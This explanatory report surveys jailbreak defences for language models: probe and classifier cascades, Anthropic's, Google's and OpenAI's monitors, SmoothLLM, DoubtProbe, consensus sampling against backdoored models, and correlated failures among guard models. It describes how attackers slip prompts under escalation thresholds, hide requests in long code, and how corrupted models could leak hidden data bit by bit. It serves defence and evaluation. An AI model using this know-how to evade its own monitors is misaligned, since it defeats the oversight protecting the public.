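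The threshold can also vary between users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, and allows vetted researchers some assistance that it blocks for others. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The base-rate formula supports this approach. The harmful share is higher among suspicious accounts, so more of the alarms are real and a lower threshold does less damage.

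### Two-stage cascades

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

1. A small screening classifier reads every exchange. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier red-teaming.
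2. If the score stays below that threshold, the answer continues and the larger classifier never sees it.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The larger classifier applies a much stricter threshold, which would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. Only this classifier can refuse.

In a cascade, the screening classifier can be over-sensitive because its flags only trigger a second check, not a refusal. It flagged about 10% of traffic. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean a million refusals a day if every flag blocked an answer.

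The whole arrangement cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. A newer and more efficient larger classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself, which leaves roughly twofold for the cascade. The reason it wasn't more is that the screening classifier was still about a third of the size of the larger one and had to read everything. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs

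1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the screening accounts for about 77% of that. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save little. The screening itself had to become cheaper.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. A linear probe reads these numbers instead of the text. At token t it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

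p_t = σ(z_t), where z_t = W·ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the raw score z_t into a probability. Training changes only W and b, not the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one list because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

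The probe is cheap because the model has already done the expensive work. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer the probe takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it has two problems that a judge of finished texts avoids. One is that a single high score stops the answer, and a long answer gives the probe thousands of chances to produce one by accident. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score over the last 16 tokens:

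z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose one token scores +8, which alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, while the 15 before it each score −4. The average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%, so the answer continues. Averages over shorter or longer stretches worked less well. In use, the system replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

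The other problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges, as they did in the first generation. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout an innocent opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share, when the right response is to treat it as harmless and wait. The researchers changed how much each position counts in training. The penalty for an exchange with label y became

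Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ),

where BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates as before, the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with an average score of +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe pays almost nothing for giving the opening a low score, provided it gives a high one when the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

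The weighting makes the highest scores matter most, and the smoothing prevents those scores from being accidental. The probe missed the most attacks when Cunningham and colleagues removed both. Using either one alone helped, and using both worked best. Using both also beat the method Sharma and colleagues had used for the first generation, which gradually switched to the highest score so far.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small screening classifier and nearly as few as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacks were recordings, so attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers. That is tolerable in a classifier used only for screening, but would be a serious fault in one that refuses requests.

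### Anthropic's production system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe as the screen. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe therefore keeps a say in the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues included it because the two tend to make different mistakes.

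They ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the combined score would have refused 0.05%. For the service with 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would mean about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals daily, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges would continue.

| | Exchange classifier alone | Two-stage cascade | Probe, then probe and classifier |
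|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all traffic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Small internal model | Linear probe |
| Share escalated | none | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 in 226,000 queries | 5 in 569,000 | 1 in 198,000 |

The system needs 3.5% of the computing that the old separate classifiers needed, or about 1% of the computing used to run the model. The larger classifier uses nearly all of this on escalated exchanges. Lowering the probe's threshold until it escalated 11% of traffic would add only about another 1% of the model's computing, which seems worthwhile to catch attacks that the probe scores just below the current threshold.

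The evidence that the system is also harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If it were as vulnerable per query as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The numbers do support the claim that a cascade with a probe is about as strong as the two-stage cascade at an eighth of the cost. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got either system to answer all eight test questions. However, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

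The December figures also cover only one model and one subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also has safeguards for cybersecurity, where harmless requests look much more like harmful ones, so a refusal rate of 0.05% may not apply there.

### Google's and OpenAI's monitors

Google's published work is on cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues built probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes the user's prompt. The probes don't examine the answer. Their cascade passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, so Google's probe, unlike Anthropic's, can flag a prompt by itself. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model, which is instructed to classify them.

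A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, presumably because its answers replaced correct ones from the probe. Cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than those with the cheaper Flash at every level of spending. Google has used the findings in probes that now guard public versions of Gemini.

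For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to check every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. Some of these classifiers read the model's activations. If any of them flags the content, it goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to sort answers into threat categories. The reasoner blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

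Topic filtering is easier than harm detection because it doesn't require distinguishing a vaccine researcher from a weapon-maker. A topic filter should therefore be less likely to miss an attack whose subject stays visible. However, it also sends every legitimate conversation on the subject to the expensive monitor, which is presumably costly for cybersecurity because so much of the traffic is programming.

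For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers while the model writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the answer resumes or stops for good. Pausing addresses a weakness of Anthropic's first-generation system, which sometimes showed harmful details before it cut the answer off, and a false alarm delays the user only briefly. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI, like anyone else who relies on probes, has to retrain and retune its classifiers for each model.

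### How a cascade fails

Later stages can't catch an attack that the screening stage misses. If the screen escalates 95% of attacks and the judge catches 95% of those, overall recall is about 90%, and even a perfect judge couldn't raise it above 95%. An attacker who refines prompts until they score below the escalation threshold avoids the more accurate judge entirely.

Anthropic argues that this is hard to do to a probe, because a prompt that tricks the model into a harmful answer has much less control over the model's internal activations. But the Google probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks in their original wording and 42% after another model had reworded them without feedback from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed the same share of the originals but only 21% of the reworded attacks. Its advantage was therefore largest on the reworded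 attacks, which a screening probe would be likely to let through. These results don't refute Anthropic's claim, because Google's probe covers a different subject and reads only prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A provider can learn very little about such misses from live traffic. Suppose the screen in the earlier example misses 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges each day, and the provider sends a random 1% of the unflagged traffic to the larger classifier as a check. On average, the sample will contain one missed attack every 20 days, and in that time the check will produce about 1,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The provider can measure false positives directly on its own users' traffic, but it has to estimate recall from attacks it collected or commissioned, which may not resemble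 the real ones.

Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request hidden in program code. A simple linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because the other tokens outweigh the few suspicious ones. Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms, since a long prompt contains so many tokens that one of them is bound to score high. One such probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long harmless ones.

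The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, much as Anthropic's smoothing does. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Neither approach reliably caught conversations that turn harmful gradually. The probe missed 26% of these, even though its training data included examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

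## Checking an answer against other samples and other models

If an attack scores below every classifier's threshold, the harmful answer reaches the user. A cross-model check can still block it, because the check releases an answer only if other models, or other samples from the same model, support it. An attacker may find wording that gets a harmful answer once from one model, and the check helps to the extent that the same wording fails on other models or in other samples.

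| What the check compares | Reason to withhold the answer | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers from one model to the same prompt | Some of the answers are refusals, or some are harmful | The same model, run several times |
| Answers to altered copies of the prompt | The answer changes when a few characters change | The same model, run several times |
| A second model's verdict on the prompt or answer | The second model objects | Another model, or the same one with different instructions |
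| The probabilities that several models give the same answer | Too few of the models were likely to write it | Several models and access to their probabilities |

Each of these checks needs at least one more run of a language model, and some need dozens. A provider could save money by running them only on exchanges that a cheap probe flags, but then the cross-model check would not run on any attack that the probe missed.

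### Several samples from one model

A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on another attempt. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models*, Luo and Gowda (2026) measured how much is missed by checking only one answer. They drew up to five answers per request from four small open models, using harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench dataset, and counted a request as successful if any answer looked harmful. The success rate rose with the number of answers, but most of the increase came from the first few, and they recommend about three answers per prompt as a practical compromise.

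Three answers are enough to expose common failures but not rare ones. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, three samples have only a 3% chance of including one, and it takes about 300 samples to reach a 95% chance. Well-trained models fail rarely, so the earlier test of Llama 2, with 100 answers per request, is a better guide to what a persistent attacker would find.

Luo and Gowda also tried two ways of detecting the harmful answers automatically. One detector used vocabulary, but it reacted mostly to instructional phrasing, so it flagged some polite refusals that listed places to get help. The other used disagreement among the answers to one prompt. It caught more of the harmful cases but raised many false alarms, because answers to innocent questions vary too. Both did worse on the models that rarely gave harmful answers. The evidence is thin, since Luo and Gowda used simple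 rules to label the answers, and one of the models produced only four successful jailbreaks in the analysis of three answers per prompt. They also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit.

A provider could turn sampling into a live defence by drawing three answers and releasing one only if at least two of the three comply with the request. For a prompt that gets a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of passing is

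3p²(1 − p) + p³.

At p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so an attacker who just repeats the prompt needs about 3,400 tries on average instead of 100. But an attacker who improves the prompt until it works 90% of the time passes the check 97% of the time. Luo and Gowda didn't test this rule, but by this arithmetic, agreement among samples defends much better against blind repetition than against refinement.

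### Altered copies of the prompt

In 2023, some of the most effective automated attacks added a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about a tenth of the characters at random usually stopped these strings from working, while a person or a model could still understand an ordinary request with a few typing errors. Their defence uses this difference.

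1. The system makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A separate test decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

Without SmoothLLM, the character-string attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2, both open models. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt, with random characters swapped in each, the rate fell below 1% on both models. Against ordinary-language prompts refined by another model, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it much more on GPT-3.5.

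If each altered copy independently has probability α of stopping the jailbreak, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4 it succeeds only 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single altered copy would. The vote strengthens whichever side is ahead, and if most copies remain jailbroken, SmoothLLM by design returns a jailbroken answer. A provider that trusts the test in step 3 would do better to refuse at that point.

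Robey and colleagues used this formula to offer a guarantee, on the assumption that an attack always fails once k or more characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Success declined smoothly as they changed more characters and never quite reached zero. For one attack on Llama 2 with random swaps, the success rate after k changes was approximately

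0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which is about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%.

They replaced the old assumption with a weaker one, that the attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their example, an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of such attacks and accepts ε = 5% would set k = 6 and use ten copies. However, the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so an attacker's chance of success still grows with each different prompt they try. The constants also came from models with 7 billion parameters, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra would expect to measure them again for another model or attack.

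In the original study, Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive test. They optimised character strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that the attack's search method could handle, and these worked no better than the ordinary strings. This is useful evidence about one family of attacks, but that family has the weakness SmoothLLM exploits. An attacker free to change methods would choose wording that survives a few typing errors. The discussion of responses to a detection covers how SmoothLLM fared against such iterative attacks.

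SmoothLLM also takes more computation, because the model has to answer N times, and lowers accuracy, because altered text is harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model. SmoothLLM held the average attack success rate to 0.4%, but the system refused 95% of ordinary instructions and 98% of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious. Because it refused nearly everything, the low attack success rate doesn't show that its vote worked. It also added about 13 times the model's normal response time. Yin and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and other settings might have refused less.

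### A second model's verdict

A provider can ask a general-purpose model to assess a prompt or answer, as the guard models described earlier do. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to stop an attack that sends thousands of randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one works. The attack depends on the kind of random variation that SmoothLLM uses for defence.

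Their evaluator checks the prompt before the main model receives it, and decides whether it is dangerous to answer or looks like an attempt to trick the model. Since the evaluator's verdicts vary too, the system runs the evaluator several times. Each "yes" adds 2 to the total and each "no" subtracts 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive. Blocking a prompt takes two "yes" verdicts out of five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator, and nine out of 25 with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model.

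The researchers tested this on 1,045 altered prompts that had already worked against leading models, and on several thousand more that they made. The evaluators blocked between 99.5% and 100% of each set. As an evaluator, Llama-3-8B blocked 99.8% of the prompts that had jailbroken it, so a model can evidently recognise attacks that work on it when it is answering.

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need roughly 500 times as many tries. This assumes that the evaluator misses prompts at random, but of the nine altered prompts they list as getting past at least one evaluator, eight were requests for slanted articles, pornography or racist abuse, and none were for help with weapons. The evaluator seems to miss requests that it doesn't classify as very dangerous, however they are spelled. An attacker with one of those eight goals may need few extra tries, while one who wants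 a weapon may need far more than 500 times as many.

The evidence on false positives is weaker. Claude blocked none of 250 normal prompts and Llama-3-8B blocked one. But a sample of 250 can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1 or 2%, which would be far too high for a large service.

The attack selected prompts only for their effect on the answering model, and no one optimised them to fool the evaluator as well. Armstrong and colleagues argue that defeating both is hard because a prompt must be clear to the answering model but obscure to the evaluator. This is plausible when the two models are equally capable, as in the test where Llama-3-8B judged prompts for itself. It is less reassuring when a small model checks prompts for a large one, because some recent models can read ciphers that smaller ones cannot.

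They also had Llama-3-8B judge the answers to 1,000 successful jailbreaks. It blocked only 760, although the shortfall may partly reflect errors by the automated grader, also Llama-3-8B, that had labelled the jailbreaks successful. It did block the answers to all three prompts in that set that the prompt evaluators had missed, which is some evidence for checking both prompts and answers.

DoubtProbe, a defence by Yin and colleagues, checks whether a prompt keeps its meaning when summarised. It uses a language model for four tasks.

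1. One call turns the prompt into a structured description of its goal and contents.
2. A second call rewrites the request from that description alone, without seeing the original.
3. A third call compares the original with the rewritten version and objects if something important has gone missing.
4. Separately, a fourth call reads the original prompt and judges whether it is harmful.

The system blocks the prompt if either the comparison or the direct judgment flags it. The idea behind the first three steps is that an attacker who hides a request inside code or an elaborate construction will often fool the model that writes the description. The rewritten request then leaves out the hidden part, and the comparison can detect the attack from that omission even when no call has understood what the attacker wanted.

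The researchers tested DoubtProbe on more than 3,600 recorded attack prompts and 1,580 harmless ones. With Qwen2.5-72B as both the protected model and the checker, the average attack success rate across the test sets fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The two halves of the system caught different attacks. When requests were hidden in program code, 0.4% of attacks succeeded against the comparison alone and 8.7% against the direct judgment alone. For fluent prompts that another model had refined, the figures were 34% and 5%. The summary leaves fluent prompts intact, so the comparison does not detect them. Against the full system, 25% of a set of role-playing prompts still succeeded, compared with 43% without a defence.

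DoubtProbe wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean about 220,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 5,000 at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's probe cascade. DoubtProbe's rate was 6.8% when Yin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B instead. They measured only 5% extra delay, because the checks run while the main model writes its answer, which the system holds back until the checks finish. That figure does not reflect the extra computation, since every prompt requires four additional calls to a large model.

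Unlike the prompt evaluator, DoubtProbe was tested against attackers who could adapt. Three automated searches each pursued 100 harmful goals against the complete system and achieved 4%, 10% and 22% of them. The 10% figure counts answers that the search's own judge scored at least 9 out of 10, because none reached the usual requirement of 10. Recorded prompts from four comparable sets of search attacks had succeeded 0% of the time, so testing with recordings alone would have missed most of the weakness. The 22% is best treated as a lower limit on what a patient attacker could achieve, because the searches were limited to between about 100 and 1,000 tries, and an attacker has used hundreds of thousands against deployed classifiers.

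### Consensus sampling

All the checks so far depend on a model or test recognising something harmful, or at least odd, in the text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, wanted a method that would work even when inspection cannot reveal the harm. For example, a corrupted model might hide a stolen password in the choice of words in an innocent-looking paragraph, or plant a subtle flaw in a long program. Mathematicians have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some such hidden messages cannot be detected from the text alone.

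Their method compares probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write that answer. If a second model was about as likely to write the answer as the model that wrote it, releasing the answer is about as safe as using the second model. If only one model was at all likely to write it, that model may be the corrupted one.

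The procedure takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It makes at most R attempts.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an answer, y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and put these in order from smallest to largest.
3. Release y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
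4. If the answer fails this test, go back to step 1. After R failures, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose the models are p_1 to p_k. The chance that a given attempt both produces y and releases it is the average of all k probabilities, from step 1, multiplied by the ratio in step 3. The average of all k cancels, leaving

g(y) = average of the s smallest values among p_1(y), …, p_k(y).

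This can't be larger than the average over any other choice of s models, including the s safest. Adding up g(y) over all unsafe answers therefore gives at most the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is the probability that it writes something unsafe. With R attempts, the total is at most R times as large:

risk of the system ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The guarantee holds for every prompt and every definition of unsafe, no matter how maliciously the other k − s models behave. Nobody has to write down what counts as unsafe. However, the guarantee isn't useful if the s safest models are themselves risky on that prompt.

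The price is abstention. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all answers, which is the chance that one attempt releases anything. The system abstains when every attempt fails, with probability

(1 − Z)^R.

Allowing more attempts reduces abstentions but weakens the guarantee. Lowering s makes the system stricter, because fewer models need to assign an answer a low probability to block its release. If s = k, there is no check, and the system releases the first answer from a randomly chosen model. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method can reduce the abstention rate without increasing the worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk.

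### A worked example

In this example, there are three models (k = 3), two are assumed to be safe (s = 2), and three attempts are allowed (R = 3). Some prompt has only three possible answers, and one of them, U, is unsafe.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
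| Chance of release once written | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| Final chance of release | 52.5% | 35% | 0% |

Releasing the answer of a randomly chosen model would produce U 30% of the time. Consensus sampling never releases U, because two of the three models would never write it. Here Z = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5, so the system abstains with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%. Model 3 also lowers the chance that the system accepts B, a good answer that both safe models often write, because it gives B zero probability.

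Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that corrupts all three models, so that each gives A a probability of 0.1 and U a probability of 0.9. The average of the two smallest values then equals the average of all three for every answer, so the system never abstains. It releases the first answer a model writes, which is U 90% of the time. The guarantee still holds but no longer limits the risk, because three times 0.9 is 2.7 and no probability can exceed 1.

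The check can fail even when only two of the three models are corrupted. If the prompt corrupts Models 2 and 3 while Model 1 keeps its original probabilities, the system releases U about 74% of the time. Setting s = 1 would prevent that, because Model 1 alone could then block U. But in the first case, where only Model 3 was bad, s = 1 would have raised the abstention rate from 12.5% to 73%.

### Why jailbreaks are a hard case

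Kalai and colleagues say that their method suits backdoors better than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model during training. With three models and s = 2, the same trigger would have to be in two of them for the guarantee to fail. A jailbreak doesn't require access to training. One prompt often works on many models, including models from different companies, and the attacker can keep revising it until it does. The guarantee depends entirely on how often different models make the same mistakes, which is an empirical question.

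Even safe models may overlap little, because two good models can answer a question with the same facts in different words, and each may give the other's exact wording a very low probability. Small differences in style compound over a long answer. If Z were 0.001, the system would need about 2,300 attempts to bring abstention down to 10%, and the guarantee would then limit risk only to about 2,300 times that of the safe models. Low overlap might also block harmful answers when several models are jailbroken, because their wording would differ too, but it would block harmless answers for the same reason.

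The experiments in the paper don't resolve this. In the more realistic one, Kalai and colleagues used 30 prompts for an image generator and three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have released a corrupted image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. However, the two honest sources were the same model sampled twice, so they assigned identical probabilities. The corrupted source assigned zero probability to every image except its own, which made it easy to spot. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't show how often two independently trained chatbots would agree.

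Short or tightly constrained answers are more promising. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", models that agree on the answer also agree on the wording. Kalai and colleagues also suggest letting a small trusted model write the final text with hints from larger ones, which would make the wording more uniform, but they leave this for future work. Another option is to multiply the chance of release in step 3 by 2^L, capped at 1. This reduces abstention but also multiplies the risk limit by 2^L.

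Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tried to eliminate abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025). When all R attempts fail, their version goes back to the rejected answers, keeps those with the highest chances of release, and returns the one that gets the highest probability from the models that rate it most likely. They report that this was safer and more useful in their experiments. But their risk limit contains an additional term, (1 − Z)^R multiplied by the chance that this last step picks something unsafe. They treat the term as negligible, but it is negligible only if R is large enough for abstention to be very rare anyway.

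In the worked example, the final step chooses U whenever at least two of the three rejected answers are U, because Model 3's 0.9 is the highest probability on the list. If the list keeps repeated answers, this happens about 8% of the time, which isn't negligible, whereas the original algorithm would never release U. The researchers also object that corrupted models can collude by giving safe answers very low probabilities. This makes unsafe answers a larger share of what consensus sampling releases, but it can't push the total risk above the original limit. Giving no answer is often the right response to a jailbreak attempt, so a method that always answers loses a useful safeguard.

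In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of long answers by comparing models one token at a time. They train several copies of one model on data from different suppliers, to prevent any single supplier's data from introducing bad behaviour. In the simplest version, the system assigns each possible next token the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. They then train a new model on the text this process produces.

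Because of the rescaling, the process always continues, even when the models barely agree. Suppose one model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.99. The lowest values are 0, 0.01 and 0, so after rescaling the system picks the middle token every time, although both models gave it a probability of only 0.01. With s = 1 and one attempt, whole-answer consensus sampling would abstain 99% of the time in this situation. Narang and colleagues also assume that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any particular bad one. This is reasonable for data from separate companies, but a jailbreak that works on every copy would violate the equivalent assumption for prompts.

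Repeated calls weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the two safest models each have a risk of one in 100,000 on a certain prompt. With R = 3, the system's risk is at most three in 100,000 per call. Over 10,000 independent calls, the chance of at least one unsafe answer can be as high as about 26%, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier answers. The per-call limit also depends on the prompt, and an attacker who refines the prompt is trying to raise the safe models' own risk. If that risk reached one in ten, the limit would be 30% on a single call.

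Hidden messages accumulate in the same way. Kalai and colleagues proved that corrupted models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per call beyond what the safe models would reveal, which is 2 bits when R = 3. The credit card numbers in their experiment were 67 bits long, so one call can leak only a small part of a number, but the guarantee doesn't rule out leaking all of it over 34 calls. The algorithm keeps no record of earlier calls, so it treats the 34th request exactly like the first.

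## Measuring whether several checks fail together

Any stack of safeguards, including consensus sampling and other cross-model checks, helps only if its components make different mistakes. Suppose a provider runs three guard models, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and blocks an exchange if any of them flags it. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar figures to explain defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. The benefit shrinks quickly if the guards tend to miss the same attacks.

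### What correlation does to the calculation

If two guards have miss rates p_1 and p_2, the chance that both miss the same attack is

p_1·p_2 + r·√(p_1(1 − p_1)·p_2(1 − p_2)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both guards miss exactly the same attacks. For two guards that each miss 10%, r = 0.6 gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, compared with 1% under independence.

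Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss for a panel of k models as an effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For three guards and r = 0.6, the effective number of votes is 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k, but averaging k correlated votes divides it only by the effective number. As k grows, that number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.6 even a hundred guards are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent votes.

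The formula assumes that every pair of guards has roughly the same correlation. If two guards are near-copies and the third is different, the average correlation doesn't show which guard to keep. The formula also describes a panel that averages its votes, whereas a stack that blocks when any guard objects fails only when every guard misses the attack. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents' actions, likewise distinguishes effective votes from joint failure.

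Pairwise correlations don't fully determine how often three guards miss together. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, assumed that some cases are harder than others for every model, with difficulty following a Beta distribution. For three guards with miss rate p, this gives a joint miss rate of

p × (pc + 1)/(c + 1) × (pc + 2)/(c + 2), with c = 1/r − 1.

| Correlation r | Effective votes (three guards) | Two guards both miss | All three miss |
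|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.2% | 7.4% |

At a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, all three guards miss the same attack about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Other failure patterns with the same pairwise correlations could give a joint miss rate anywhere from 2.8% to 6.4%, so a defender has to count joint misses directly.

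### Evidence that models err alike

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. A recent replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap in failures.

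Language models answering questions behave similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore add less variety than a defender expects.

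Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. In each of the three pairs of models with the most correlated errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

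*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a clearer benefit from mixing model families. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Even so, its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

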